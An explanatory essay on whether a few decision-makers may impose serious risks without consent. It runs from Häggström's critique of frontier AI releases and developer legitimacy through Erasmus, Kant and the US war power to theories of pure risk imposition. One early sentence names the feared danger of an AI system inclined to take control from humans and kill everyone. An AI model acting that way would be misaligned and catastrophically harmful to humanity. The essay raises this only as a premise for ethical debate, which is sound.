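# Consent to Risks Decided by a Few, from War to AI Deployment

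## What is the argument from lack of consent?

According to the argument from lack of consent, a small group may not expose other people to a serious danger unless those people have agreed to it. Philosophers, most famously Kant, first used it against rulers who took their subjects to war, and critics of the AI industry now use it against the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

In a recent version of the argument, from *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine riding in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. The taxi nears a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a waiting ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. Any sane passenger would decline, because a successful jump would save five minutes and the chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car is 1%.

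In August 2025, Häggström compared the taxi case to a decision facing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about whether to release the company's next AI model, GPT-5. OpenAI released it that month. In both cases, someone hopes for a benefit but risks a far greater harm. In the AI case, the danger is a system able and inclined to take control from humans and perhaps to kill everyone. Häggström lists three differences. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are larger on both sides, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and a benefit of a product useful to many millions of people instead of five minutes. The driver also asks the passengers, whereas Altman asked almost none of the people whose lives, on this view, he was about to risk.

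Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The second is the most open to dispute, because the benefits grow along with the dangers, and someone who expects enormous benefits will see it as a reason for less restraint. The argument from lack of consent starts from the third difference, which does not depend on how large the benefits are.

The taxi case is simpler than AI deployment, though. All three passengers are present, able to understand the danger, and able to refuse. They would also gain the five minutes, and they ordered the ride, whereas most of the people a new AI model might endanger never asked for the model.

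### Developers and deployment decisions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. General-purpose models can do a broad range of tasks, while narrow models are trained for a specific job. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws this distinction and notes that people know neither what effects frontier models will have nor how likely those effects are. Few firms train frontier models, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as convenient for lawmakers, because they can more easily see what the industry is doing. In the argument from lack of consent, the small number of firms is part of the complaint.

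A deployment decision is a developer's choice whether to use a model internally, release it, restrict who gets it, or hold it back. Release attracts the most attention, but internal use also carries risks. Häggström, drawing on work by the evaluation group METR, points out that a company must run a model among its own staff before it can test the model for dangerous abilities, so some exposure comes before any test result.

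People outside the company who did not choose to use the system are third parties. Someone who has never opened a chatbot is a third party to the release of GPT-5, much as a person on the canal bank would be to the taxi's jump.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A few people decide whether to take some action.
2. Other people bear a serious risk from that action.
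3. Imposing a serious risk on people requires their consent.
4. The people who bear this risk have not consented to it.
5. So the decision wrongs them, or the people who took it lacked the standing to take it.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about who decides how frontier AI reaches the public and who bears the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that surveyed experts in repeated rounds, provides some evidence. Its 272 experts judged the public the most vulnerable group. For most risks, they placed primary responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Air passengers are likewise exposed to crashes that engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing. But according to the study, the mechanisms that protect the exposed party in aviation or medicine barely exist for AI. These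 ratings show who the experts think should answer for the risks, but they are weaker evidence about who actually makes the decisions.

Without the word "serious" in steps 2 and 3, the argument would forbid crossing the street, since, as Häggström observes, any pedestrian has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He would not object if the taxi driver proposed a maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone on board. A risk becomes large enough to need permission somewhere between that figure and 1%, but step 3 does not include an exact threshold.

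Step 2 also doesn't require that anything go wrong. Häggström's historical example is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people in charge did not know that then. If the argument is sound, a complaint against them would be about what they were prepared to risk, so the harmless outcome would not refute it.

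Step 3 raises most of the philosophical questions. Why did philosophers deny rulers the right to start wars without consent, and does their reasoning apply to a company, which commands no army and claims no right to rule? What is wrong with exposing someone to a risk they did not accept if no harm results? Can large expected benefits replace consent? A practical question is whether millions of people can consent to anything, since giving each of them a veto would stop almost every large project.

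Step 4 can also be challenged, even though it seems to simply report a fact. The public may have already agreed by using the products or by electing governments that allow them. Anyone who denies this needs to explain what would count as asking the public.

Step 5 can conclude either that the decider wrongs someone or that the decider lacks standing. The second conclusion is easier to reach, because a decider can lack standing even where nobody can point to an injury. To wrong someone, the decider must do something to that person that gives them a complaint of their own.

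### Four things that people call consent

Steps 3 and 4 both use the word "consent", and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in each. For example, someone can't defend step 3 by taking consent to mean public approval in a loose sense, and then support step 4 by pointing out that nobody has signed a form.

Actual consent is agreement that a person really gives, knowing what is at stake and able to refuse. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the usual conditions are that the patient has the capacity to decide, has received and understood the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. Patients can also withdraw their consent. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds a limit on what people can agree to. Most legal systems will not enforce a person's agreement to become a slave or to be killed, however freely the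 person made it.

Tacit consent is agreement inferred from conduct, such as staying, using or not objecting. A patient who sees the needle and silently holds out her arm has consented to the blood draw. Her gesture counts because she and the nurse share a convention about what it means. Many philosophers treat tacit consent as a form of actual consent when such a convention exists. Without one, silence may only mean that nobody asked. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that people who consent to a government, expressly or tacitly, are bound to obey its laws.

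Hypothetical consent is the agreement that a reasonable person would give if asked, though nobody has actually agreed. The standard example is an unconscious accident victim on whom surgeons operate at once. They assume that she would say yes, because most people would and nothing suggests that she is an exception. This is persuasive in an emergency room, where the patient cannot speak and delay may kill her. The philosopher Jean Hampton suggested that in politics, hypothetical consent implies a Platonic conception of authority, after Plato's proposal that specially virtuous philosophers should rule. This makes sense because somebody has to judge what reasonable people would accept, and that person ends up deciding for everyone else.

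Collective authorization is approval by a public procedure, such as a legislature or a referendum, that binds even those who voted against it. When a parliament changes the speed limit, it affects every road user's risk of death, but hardly anyone thinks each of them must consent individually. The outvoted minority has not consented in the way a patient does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes a democratic theory in which the vote can still bind them, within limits, because the procedure treats every citizen as an equal in making the law.

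Häggström's argument moves from the first of these to the last. He begins by claiming that Altman may not risk Häggström's life without Häggström's informed consent, then concludes that the medical model does not suit engineering projects that affect whole societies. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", which would take elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who understood the subject. He finds neither at present. In his version, step 3 is the claim that collective authorization is required, and step 4 is the claim that it is missing. The objection that eight billion people could never each sign a consent form therefore does not by itself answer his argument.

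### A bad decision, or someone else's decision

Critics of AI companies often complain both that the companies are reckless and that they act without the public's permission. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a 2026 polemic, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of releasing dangerous technology without the permission of the people. It also compares their leaders to the head of a fertilizer company who announces that a new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. That comparison would have force even if the company had held a vote, and the complaint about permission would remain even if the product were safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned of AI risk, combined the two complaints in February 2026, when he said that governments were letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" and called this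 a dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). His charge against governments adds an objection about who should have been in control to his warning about the danger.

A hospital case shows how the two complaints differ. An adult of sound mind, a Jehovah's Witness, refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. If the doctors respect her refusal and she dies, many people will think that she decided badly, but she had the right to decide. If the doctors transfuse her against her will and she recovers, their decision was good for her health, but they had no right to make it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent describes the requirement, doctors may not give a competent adult substantial treatment without her consent, even when they recommend it for her own good, unless others are in severe jeopardy.

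Complaints about a decider's standing and about the quality of the decision can also apply separately to AI deployment. A developer might release a model without asking anyone, even though every competent assessor thinks it safe and useful. In that case, only the complaint about standing applies. An elected legislature might also debate a dangerous model in the open and approve it by a wide margin, which leaves only the complaint about quality.

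Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has accepted that the complaint about standing applies to him. When the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He said in the same interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Congress had then passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, and this left the companies largely to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei later told another interviewer that there was "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading (Fortune, 2026). These remarks are compatible with thinking that Anthropic decides well.

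Deciding carefully and openly would not supply what he says is missing either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. It argues that publishing such a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects, and that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy". A harder question is whether expertise gives developers the right to decide. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) defends strong developer control over whether to release a model at all, arguing that the developer may see a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, before anyone else can. But knowing the most about a danger does not by itself give someone the right to decide for others, just as doctors usually have no right to decide for their patients even though they know more about the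 risks of a treatment.

Theories of legitimacy, the standing to make decisions for others, differ on how closely that standing is tied to deciding well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) compares several of them. Philip Pettit separates legitimacy from justice completely, so a state may have either without the other. John Rawls holds that just institutions are always legitimate, but that legitimate institutions can be unjust. Joseph Raz comes closest to the defenders of expert control. He argues that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A Razian could therefore treat superior knowledge as part of a claim to decide, but a developer would still have to show that deferring to the developer serves the people exposed to the risk and not only its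 customers.

Some writers look for reasons to want public control that would hold even if experts chose as well as the public would. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines one of them, the claim that whoever sets a model's limits coerces its users through the model. A proponent has to show that such coercion is possible and unjustified, and then that a democratic procedure could justify it where rule by experts could not. Because that argument is about users, third parties who never use the model seem to need a different one, and the obvious candidate is that they were put at risk without agreeing to it.

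## Why did philosophers deny rulers the right to start wars without consent?

A king who starts a war decides to put other people in danger. His subjects supply the soldiers and the taxes, and suffer most of the deaths. Philosophers worked out the demand for consent to war in detail long before anyone applied it to a technology. Immanuel Kant gave the two best-known arguments in the 1790s. In his incentive argument, he predicts that people who bear the burdens of a war will seldom vote for one. His argument from right concerns what a ruler may do with other people's lives, whichever way they would vote.

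### Erasmus on who pays for war

The Dutch scholar Erasmus made the same demand before Kant, in *The Complaint of Peace* (1517), in which Peace, imagined as a goddess, complains about how people treat her. Erasmus insists that no king, minister or clique of ambitious men should take a country to war, because doing so needs, in an old English translation, "the full and unanimous consent of the whole people".

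Erasmus thought the stakes alone called for consent. A war can destroy the state, and nobody can end one at will. Small wars tend to grow and eventually reach people who had no part in the quarrel. He also argued that kings wage war in complete personal safety and great men grow rich on it, while most of the harm falls on farmers, tradesmen and manufacturers who gave no cause for it. He wrote that a good king would not be lavish with blood and treasure that were not "his own".

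A literal requirement of unanimity would give every subject a veto. That may not have troubled Erasmus, who held that almost any peace, however unjust, is better than the most just war. He made an exception for purely defensive wars against invaders. But he designed no assembly to collect the people's consent. Most of his advice is for kings, whom he urges to let wise men arbitrate their disputes, listen to the old, and ignore advisers who live off public misfortune. If a war could not be avoided, he wanted its worst effects to fall on the people who caused it.

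### Kant's incentive argument

Kant used a similar complaint, that kings stay safe in the wars they start, to argue for a particular kind of constitution. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) is written as a mock treaty that sets out conditions for ending war, and its first "definitive article" requires every state to have a republican constitution. By a republic he meant a representative government in which the people who carry out the laws do not also make them. Kant thought even a king could govern in this spirit, and he mentions Frederick II of Prussia, who at least claimed to be merely the first servant of the state.

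Kant argues that war in a republic requires the consent of the citizens, who will consider what it would mean for them before they agree. They would have to fight, pay for the war with their own money, repair the damage afterwards, and carry a national debt that further wars would keep them from ever paying off. Kant thought it entirely natural that they would hesitate to begin "such a poor game". A ruler who treats the state as his property has no such reason to hesitate, because war doesn't take away his dinners, his hunting, his country houses or his court. He can therefore decide on war "as on a pleasure party", for trivial reasons, and leave his diplomats to justify it.

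The argument depends on whether the person who decides to go to war also bears the losses. It doesn't require kings to be wicked or citizens to be kind. Suppose a war would win the crown a province worth 10, but the population would lose 50. The king would go ahead, although the country as a whole would lose 40. If the people who would lose the 50 decided by vote, they would refuse.

Anything that hides or shifts the burden of war therefore weakens the restraint, even in a republic. Borrowing is one example, and one of Kant's "preliminary articles" forbids states to borrow for war. He observed that creditors do not all demand repayment at once, so a government can build up a huge war fund on credit, which makes it easy for rulers to go to war. Smith, in *Immanuel Kant on War and Peace*, explains that Kant had in mind the English system of war finance that began with the founding of the Bank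 of England in 1694. Until then, the threat of bankruptcy had limited how long a war could last. Kant also wanted standing armies to disappear in time, partly because an army can become so expensive to maintain that a short war looks cheaper than continued peace.

Kant did not promise that republics would always avoid war. In *The Kantian Federation*, Caranti calls Kant's argument from citizens' aversion to war probabilistic and points out that Kant's whole plan also falls short of a guarantee. Kant believed that only a world state could secure lasting peace, but he settled for a voluntary league, so war could break out again even if every state became a republic and joined.

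### Kant's argument from right

Kant makes his other argument in the *Doctrine of Right*, first published in February 1797 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*). In section 55, he asks what right a state has to use its own subjects in a war against other states. The state uses up their property and their lives, or at least exposes them to danger, without letting them decide for themselves whether to go. Because Kant counts exposure to danger as well as death, a soldier who comes home unhurt could still complain that nobody obtained his consent.

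Online Library of Liberty's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives* reprints a passage in which Kant presents a defense of the ruler that he attributes to a mere jurist. The jurist argues that people may do as they like with what they have made. A farmer may slaughter his sheep or dig up his potatoes, because without human work there would be far fewer of them. Likewise, a country has more people than it would without a government, because families could not spread across a territory that enemies and wild animals kept laying waste. On this view, the subjects are mostly the sovereign's product, so he may lead them to war as if he were taking them hunting.

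Kant doesn't dispute that government makes a large population possible, but he denies that this makes the population anybody's property. He says the jurist's principle applies to animals but not to citizens, who are members of the state and share in making its laws. Citizens are also ends in themselves, which for Kant means that nobody may treat them merely as tools for someone else's purposes. The state may therefore demand such dangerous service only if citizens have freely consented, through their representatives, to "every separate declaration of war".

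This last condition is demanding, because citizens don't agree to a particular war merely by accepting a constitution that allows wars or by voting for the present government. A ruler also can't treat their staying in the country and paying taxes as tacit consent.

Elsewhere in the book, Kant relies on an old legal maxim that helps explain why a vote would remove the wrong, which is that a willing person suffers no injury. Someone who decides for another person may always wrong him, but people cannot wrong themselves by their own decisions, so Kant concludes that only the united will of the people should make law. The maxim fits a unanimous people better than a parliament. A citizen whose representative voted against the war is not willing in any ordinary sense, so if the decision binds him, it does so through collective authorization and not his own agreement.

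Kant also wavers between consent that people give and consent that they would give. *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Jonathan Bennett's modern English version of the 1795 essay, defines freedom as the right to obey only laws that a person could have consented to. The *Doctrine of Right* defines it as the right to obey only laws to which the citizen has consented. Just after he demands a vote on each war, Kant derives the ruler's right to call people up to fight from the ruler's duty to them, and adds that we must regard the people as having given their approval. If hypothetical consent were enough, a king could satisfy Kant by asking himself what reasonable subjects would accept, and a separate vote on every war would have no purpose. This is a good reason to think that Kant wanted representatives actually to vote.

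### If voters turn out to like war

The argument from right would hold even if Kant was wrong that voters are reluctant to go to war. If a republic's citizens loved fighting and approved a new war every year, while the king next door kept the peace for decades, the incentive argument would fail for these two countries. But if the republic's president started a war without asking the citizens, he would still be treating them as a farmer treats his sheep. He could not justify this by saying they would have agreed, any more than a surgeon could justify operating on a conscious patient without asking by saying the patient would have agreed.

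A king could also solve the incentive problem without asking anyone, by leading the charge himself and paying for the campaign out of his own fortune. This would satisfy Erasmus's wish that wars should hurt the people who cause them, and it would give the king good reason to be careful, but his subjects still would not have agreed to march. For someone who cares only about incentives, voting is one of several ways to make a ruler feel the harm of war, and an easier or more reliable way would be better. Under the argument from right, no other incentive can replace the subjects' consent.

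Unlike the incentive argument, the argument from right gives no reason to expect peace and no grounds for condemning a foolish war that parliament approved. It is also persuasive only to people who already accept that a ruler may not use his subjects as he uses his property. Someone who judges institutions purely by their results can reject it and still take the incentive argument seriously as a hypothesis about which constitutions lead to fewer deaths.

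### Congress and the power to declare war

The United States wrote a consent requirement into its constitution before Kant published either argument. Article I gives Congress the power "To declare War", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 2*. The draft had let Congress "make" war, and the delegates to the constitutional convention debated this on August 17, 1787.

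*The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, James Madison's notes, record that Pierce Butler of South Carolina wanted to give the power to make war to the president, who "will not make war but when the Nation will support it". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts answered that he had never expected to hear such a motion in a republic. According to American Foreign Relations' *The Constitution The war power*, no other delegate supported Butler.

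Butler was in effect proposing hypothetical consent. His president would estimate what the nation would support and act on that estimate. If he judged well, the country might fight exactly the wars it would have voted for. But the nation could not correct him before the fighting began, and he alone would decide whether it would support the war.

According to the National Park Service, Butler also worried that a full Congress would react too slowly, as did Charles Pinckney, another South Carolinian. Pinckney proposed leaving the decision to the Senate. He thought small states could safely have an equal vote there, since they too have "their all at stake" in a war. Like Kant later, he based the right to a vote on exposure to the danger, but he applied this principle to states instead of persons.

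The delegates also hesitated to leave decisions about war solely to "a branch so close to popular passions", according to Justia's *Declaration of War*. Madison and Gerry moved to change Congress's power to "make" war into a power to "declare" it, so that the president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. In Justia's reading, the change probably also made clear that the conduct of a war belonged to the president alone. Butler, seconded by Gerry, then moved to give Congress the power to declare peace as well, but the convention unanimously rejected the motion.

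The clause requires the people's representatives to agree to a war at the start, but not to agree again as it goes on. A war they approved as a short campaign may last for years. If Erasmus was right that nobody can end a war at will, representatives who vote for one commit the people to a danger whose size they cannot know at the time.

Madison's *Universal Peace* (1792), a newspaper essay, distinguishes wars that a government wants from wars that the people themselves want. A constitution can prevent the first kind by making the government obey the people, but this does not prevent the second. For those wars, Madison proposed lasting constitutional rules to restrain a society's passing impulses, including one that would make each generation bear the cost of its own wars. In a passage reprinted in Harper's Magazine's *Madison on Containing the War Power and War Spending* (2007), he added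 that part of the money should come from taxes that people notice, to "keep the people awake". If taxes were folded into other payments, people might not notice the government misspending their money.

Like Kant, Madison thought people are careful about war when they pay for it, but he added that voters can avoid paying much as a king can. If they borrow for a war, they can enjoy the victory and leave the debt to grandchildren who had no vote. In his essay's conclusion, which the Online Library of Liberty reprints as *Madison on Universal and Perpetual Peace*, he therefore lists debt and hidden taxes as causes of war, alongside governments that ignore the people's will. In his article against war loans three years later, Kant instead argued that easy credit makes it easy for rulers to fight and that the eventual bankruptcy harms other states.

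### Are voters more cautious than kings?

Voters have sometimes been eager for war even when they would have to fight it themselves. In 415 BC, the Athenian assembly voted enthusiastically to send a fleet against Sicily, although many of the men who voted would sail with it. The expedition ended in disaster.

Erasmus attributed enthusiasm of this kind to rulers, who he wrote invent a reason for war when they lack a good one and teach their people to hate the names of foreign countries. Pamphlets and sermons help teach an Englishman that a Frenchman is his natural enemy because he is French. Such propaganda weakens both of Kant's arguments. Voters who have absorbed it will underestimate the burdens of war, so their vote restrains the government less. Their agreement is also poor as consent, because they lack the kind of accurate information that doctors must give patients.

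A defender of Kant can reply that he predicted only that voters would tend to choose war less often than rulers who need no votes, and one reckless assembly does not disprove a tendency. Kant would also not have counted Athens as a republic in his sense, because he held that none of the ancient republics had a representative system. And if rulers have to lie to the public to get a war, the need for consent at least makes war somewhat harder to start.

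Testing the tendency means looking at wars of every kind. Caranti lists the rise of democratic peace theory in the early 1980s among the reasons for renewed interest in Kant's essay. The theory's best-known claim is that democracies rarely or never fight one another. Even if true, this only partly supports the incentive argument. A war against a dictatorship kills voters and raises their taxes just as a war against a democracy does, so voters who fear these harms should avoid both. If democracies kept the peace among themselves but attacked other states as readily as kings do, fear of these harms could not explain the difference. Mutual trust or shared institutions would be better explanations. Kant himself did not rely only on voters' caution, as his plan also called for a league of states and a right of foreigners to visit other countries.

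The incentive argument also implies that a government should find less support for war if it conscripts its soldiers than if it relies on paid volunteers. Support should fall most among people who might have to serve and their families. But if a draft changed the minds only of the young men liable for service, it would do little to restrain the electorate, because most voters are too old to be called up. Quick wars against weak enemies should also meet little resistance, because most voters would lose almost nothing. The argument from right still applies to these wars, because a soldier can die in a small war too.

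### Whose consent counts

A parliament can vote for war without the agreement of the people who will fight. A legislator of sixty may vote for a war that kills a conscript of twenty who opposed it. Kant accepted this, and held that once the representatives have approved a war, the state has the right to demand its citizens' services. He describes citizens as passive individually, but active insofar as they together make up the sovereign. In his defense, a state that let each person refuse would be unable to protect anyone, including the people who refused. That is a good reason to accept a collective decision, but the conscript still has not consented to the war.

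Kant did not think that a private contract with each soldier would solve the problem either. Paying men to kill or to be killed, he wrote in *Perpetual Peace*, seems to use them as machines and tools in the hands of the state. He also objected to rulers hiring out their troops to another state against an enemy the two did not share, because this used up subjects as though they were things. He did not object to citizens training voluntarily from time to time to defend themselves and their country. A paid soldier has agreed to serve, perhaps before anyone knew which war he would fight, but on Kant's view the state would still need its citizens' approval for that war.

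The citizens whose approval Kant wanted were also a small part of the population. Only those he called active citizens could vote. He classed servants, apprentices, minors and all women as passive citizens, along with a woodcutter employed on a landowner's estate. The landowner could therefore vote on a war in which the woodcutter might die.

*The Bias Against Dependence* claims that Kant never justified this exclusion, and examines the explanations scholars have offered for him, including that people who depend on others cannot judge independently. Davies argues in *Kant on civil self-sufficiency* that Kant wanted to keep certain kinds of corruption out of lawmaking, and that he reserved the vote for people whose survival was not under the authority of any private individual. *The Bias Against Dependence* accepts that passive citizenship was a condition of social dependence, but adds that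 Kant distrusted the judgment of some groups, including women.

Corruption was a danger where an employer could watch his servants vote, but a secret ballot deals with it without excluding the servants. The exclusion also fits badly with Kant's own complaint against the ruler, that people are not livestock, which is as true of the woodcutter as of the landowner. Dropping the exclusion would strengthen the argument, but it would leave open the general question of who must have a say in a danger that many people share.

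People in the enemy country have no vote, even though the war may kill more of them than of the citizens who approved it. Section 55 covers only what a state may do to its own subjects. Kant treats the enemy separately, and allows a state that considers itself injured to use force because no court exists to hear its case. He regards this condition as deeply defective. He writes in *Perpetual Peace* that victory does not decide who was right, and that each state judges its own case. A parliament could vote unanimously for a war of conquest, and so meet the demand for consent at home, but still wrong the people its army conquered.

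Kant also gave citizens little recourse if a ruler ignored them. He held that subjects may never use force against the supreme authority, however bad the constitution, since an authority they could rightfully resist would not be supreme. He allowed the legislature to remove the head of the executive but not to punish him. Kant did see that control over money could shift control over war. He thought a powerful ruler of his time, evidently Louis XVI of France, made a great error of judgment when he tried to escape his debts by handing them to the people. The people then needed the power to prevent new debts from extravagance or war, and the king's sovereignty passed to them.

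### When there is no time to ask

Few people would want a government to wait for parliament to finish debating before it repels an invasion. Roger Sherman of Connecticut told the American convention that the executive should be able "to repel and not to commence war", and Erasmus made a similar exception for defensive wars. The same reasoning lets surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim without her consent. The comparison also limits the exception, because surgeons have to ask the patient once she is awake, and a government can go to the legislature once it has stopped the attack.

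Rulers can easily stretch such an exception. Erasmus complained that kings always claim others forced them into war, when their own anger, ambition and folly drove them to it. Kant made the exception easier to stretch by allowing a state to act first when a neighbor arms for war, and by counting the mere growth of another state's power as a threat. But a neighbor usually takes years to grow powerful, which leaves plenty of time for a vote. Even if Kant was right that a state may act against such a neighbor, its ruler has no excuse for not asking his citizens first.

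Nuclear weapons strain the exception more than anything Kant or Madison knew. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, so a president who believes an attack is under way has no time to consult a legislature before responding. Kant objected to war loans because they made it easy for rulers to go to war, and nuclear weapons remove further obstacles. A government that already has nuclear missiles can use them without raising a mass army or a new tax, so citizens who oppose the war cannot delay it by refusing to enlist.

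However, lack of time justifies acting without consent only when a government is responding to an attack. A government that intends to strike first chooses the moment, so it can ask the legislature beforehand, as it can with any other declaration of war. Kant asked for consent to each war. Elected legislatures that fund the weapons every year have approved only the arsenal, although defenders of leaving the choice to a president might count that funding as approval to use it.

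## What is wrong with exposing someone to a risk they did not accept?

On Kant's view, even a soldier who came home from a war unhurt could have a complaint against his ruler. Later philosophers have used a smaller case to study what such a complaint would be about. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping friend, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the friend never finds out.

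Philosophers call this a pure risk, one that a person imposes on another and that never results in harm. The friend has no injury and no frightening memory, yet most people think the gunman wronged him. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, observes that no amount of enjoyment could justify the gunman's action, that a bystander could rightly use force to stop him, and that the state could punish him. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right, but it cannot be the right not to be harmed, because nobody harmed the friend.

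The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein avoids the puzzle by counting the risk itself as a harm. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, objects that when people speak of a risk, they are often describing only their own lack of knowledge. Suppose a toxin sickens a quarter of the adults who breathe it, and only people with a certain trait fall ill. A worker without the trait was never going to fall ill, so the 25% figure describes the group and not him. The sleeping friend was in a similar position once the cylinder had stopped with the bullet in another chamber.

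In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) thinks the friend has a complaint whoever is right about this. He imagines a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims at his companion, and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so the companion was never in danger. The man still should not have done it, because a reasonable person in his place would have assumed that the pistol might be loaded. The same reasoning applies to the people who ordered the first nuclear test before anyone was certain that the atmosphere could not ignite.

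### The paralysis problem

If people have a right not to be exposed to any risk of harm, the gunman infringed it, but so does a neighbor who makes toast, because toasters occasionally start fires, and so does anyone who drives past a pedestrian. If nobody may infringe a right without permission, the neighbor and the driver would first have to ask everyone who might get hurt. Any of those people could then veto the activity, just as any subject could have vetoed a war under Erasmus's demand for unanimity. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Robert Nozick in the 1970s and Judith Jarvis Thomson after him both saw how hard it is to say which risks a right should cover.

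One response is to set a threshold, so that people have a right only against risks above, say, one in 500,000. The chance that making a slice of toast kills the neighbor is perhaps one in billions, so this threshold allows toast and still forbids ordinary Russian roulette. But suppose the gunman first picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance that his friend dies falls to one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but hardly anyone would say he may pull the trigger for fun.

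Thresholds also give strange results when a risk is spread over many people. David McCarthy, a philosopher who defends a right against every risk, imagines a man with a toxic chemical to dump. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with one neighbor, the neighbor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in the river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. With a threshold between those two figures, dumping in the pond infringes a right and dumping in the river doesn't, so the river seems the better choice. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person downstream is harmed is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%, compared with 0.1% for the pond.

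It is also hard to justify any particular threshold. Property rights have no threshold, since stealing a hairpin infringes the owner's right just as stealing a car does. A philosopher who sets the threshold at one in 500,000 instead of one in five million needs a reason. If the reason is that the lower threshold would forbid driving, then the choice only reflects a judgment about driving made on other grounds.

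The other solution keeps the right against every risk but allows people to infringe it for good enough reasons, provided they compensate those they endanger. McCarthy argues that rights in general work this way. A man who suddenly falls ill may take medicine from someone else's large stock if he would otherwise die. Similarly, a driver might permissibly infringe a pedestrian's right against risk and owe her compensation.

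It is unclear when the driver has to pay compensation. If he owes it to everyone he endangers, he has to trace every pedestrian he passed and send each a fraction of a cent, which would be so impractical that he could not drive. If he owes it only when he hits someone, the duty is manageable, but then the gunman owes his sleeping friend nothing, even though the right was supposed to explain the friend's complaint. And if the driver kills the pedestrian, he cannot compensate her. Smith also describes the worry that a right cannot be worth much if somebody's wish for toast can override it.

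Nozick suggested that driving and mining are acceptable because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives, whereas Russian roulette is neither. Smith doubts that this explains the difference. Making toast would be no worse if few people owned toasters, and roulette would be little better in a society that treasured it as a custom. McCarthy, following Thomson, points instead to intentions, because the gunman means to impose a risk while the neighbor making toast only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who is offered a slice of toast if he will play roulette on his neighbor with the 100,000 revolvers. He only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but if he accepts, he is hardly better than the original gunman.

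Smith's own solution is to measure risk in a second way, by how much explanation a harm would need if it happened. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so nothing unusual has to go wrong for the friend to die, however many revolvers there are. If a neighbor died because someone made toast, the death would need an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith therefore proposes a right against harms that would be normal results of what someone does, even if those harms are improbable.

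This account separates Russian roulette from making toast better than any threshold of probability does. It has more trouble with industrial disasters, because they usually happen only when several safeguards fail, and each failure needs an explanation. A badly run chemical plant could then count as a low risk to its neighbors even if an explosion was considerably probable. Smith allows that people might have both a right against normal harms and a right against probable harms. The second right would protect the plant's neighbors, but we would again have to decide how probable a harm must be to violate it.

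### Risks that people may impose without asking

Steigleder argues that people have a right against being put at risk of any harm that matters morally, unless whoever creates the risk has a good enough reason. They also have a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because banning every such action would restrict everyone's freedom too much. He gives the first right priority because the person who acts can choose whether to create the danger, while the person affected usually cannot.

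Some risks are therefore generally permitted. A reader may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and could replace it, but not if it is a signed first edition. Steigleder also puts sober driving in this group, even though cars kill people, because a careful driver who follows the traffic rules can be fairly sure of not hitting a pedestrian who follows them too.

Other risks are generally prohibited, including serious dangers that the agent cannot control. Steigleder also includes dangers that seem controllable but would harm a great many people if they materialized. An agent may impose a prohibited risk only with a special justification, such as the informed and voluntary consent of the people affected. Another possible justification is that the danger belongs to a social practice that protects everyone's rights better than its absence would. Criminal courts sometimes convict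 innocent people, for example, but people would be less safe without courts. Steigleder requires society to support those hurt by such practices.

Steigleder's consent condition is also stricter than it first appears. A worker with a family to feed may rationally prefer a job with dangerous chemicals to no job. Steigleder denies that this entitles the employer to expose the worker to the chemicals, particularly if safety measures would be easy to take. A surgeon may rely on a patient's choice between a risky operation and death because the surgeon did not create that choice, whereas the employer partly created the worker's.

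Steigleder admits that his treatment of driving is controversial. Careful drivers sometimes kill people because their brakes fail, and cars have killed so many people that a critic could reasonably call the danger uncontrolled. His principles identify what the critic and the driver disagree about, but we still need a wider theory of rights to determine what counts as a sufficient reason.

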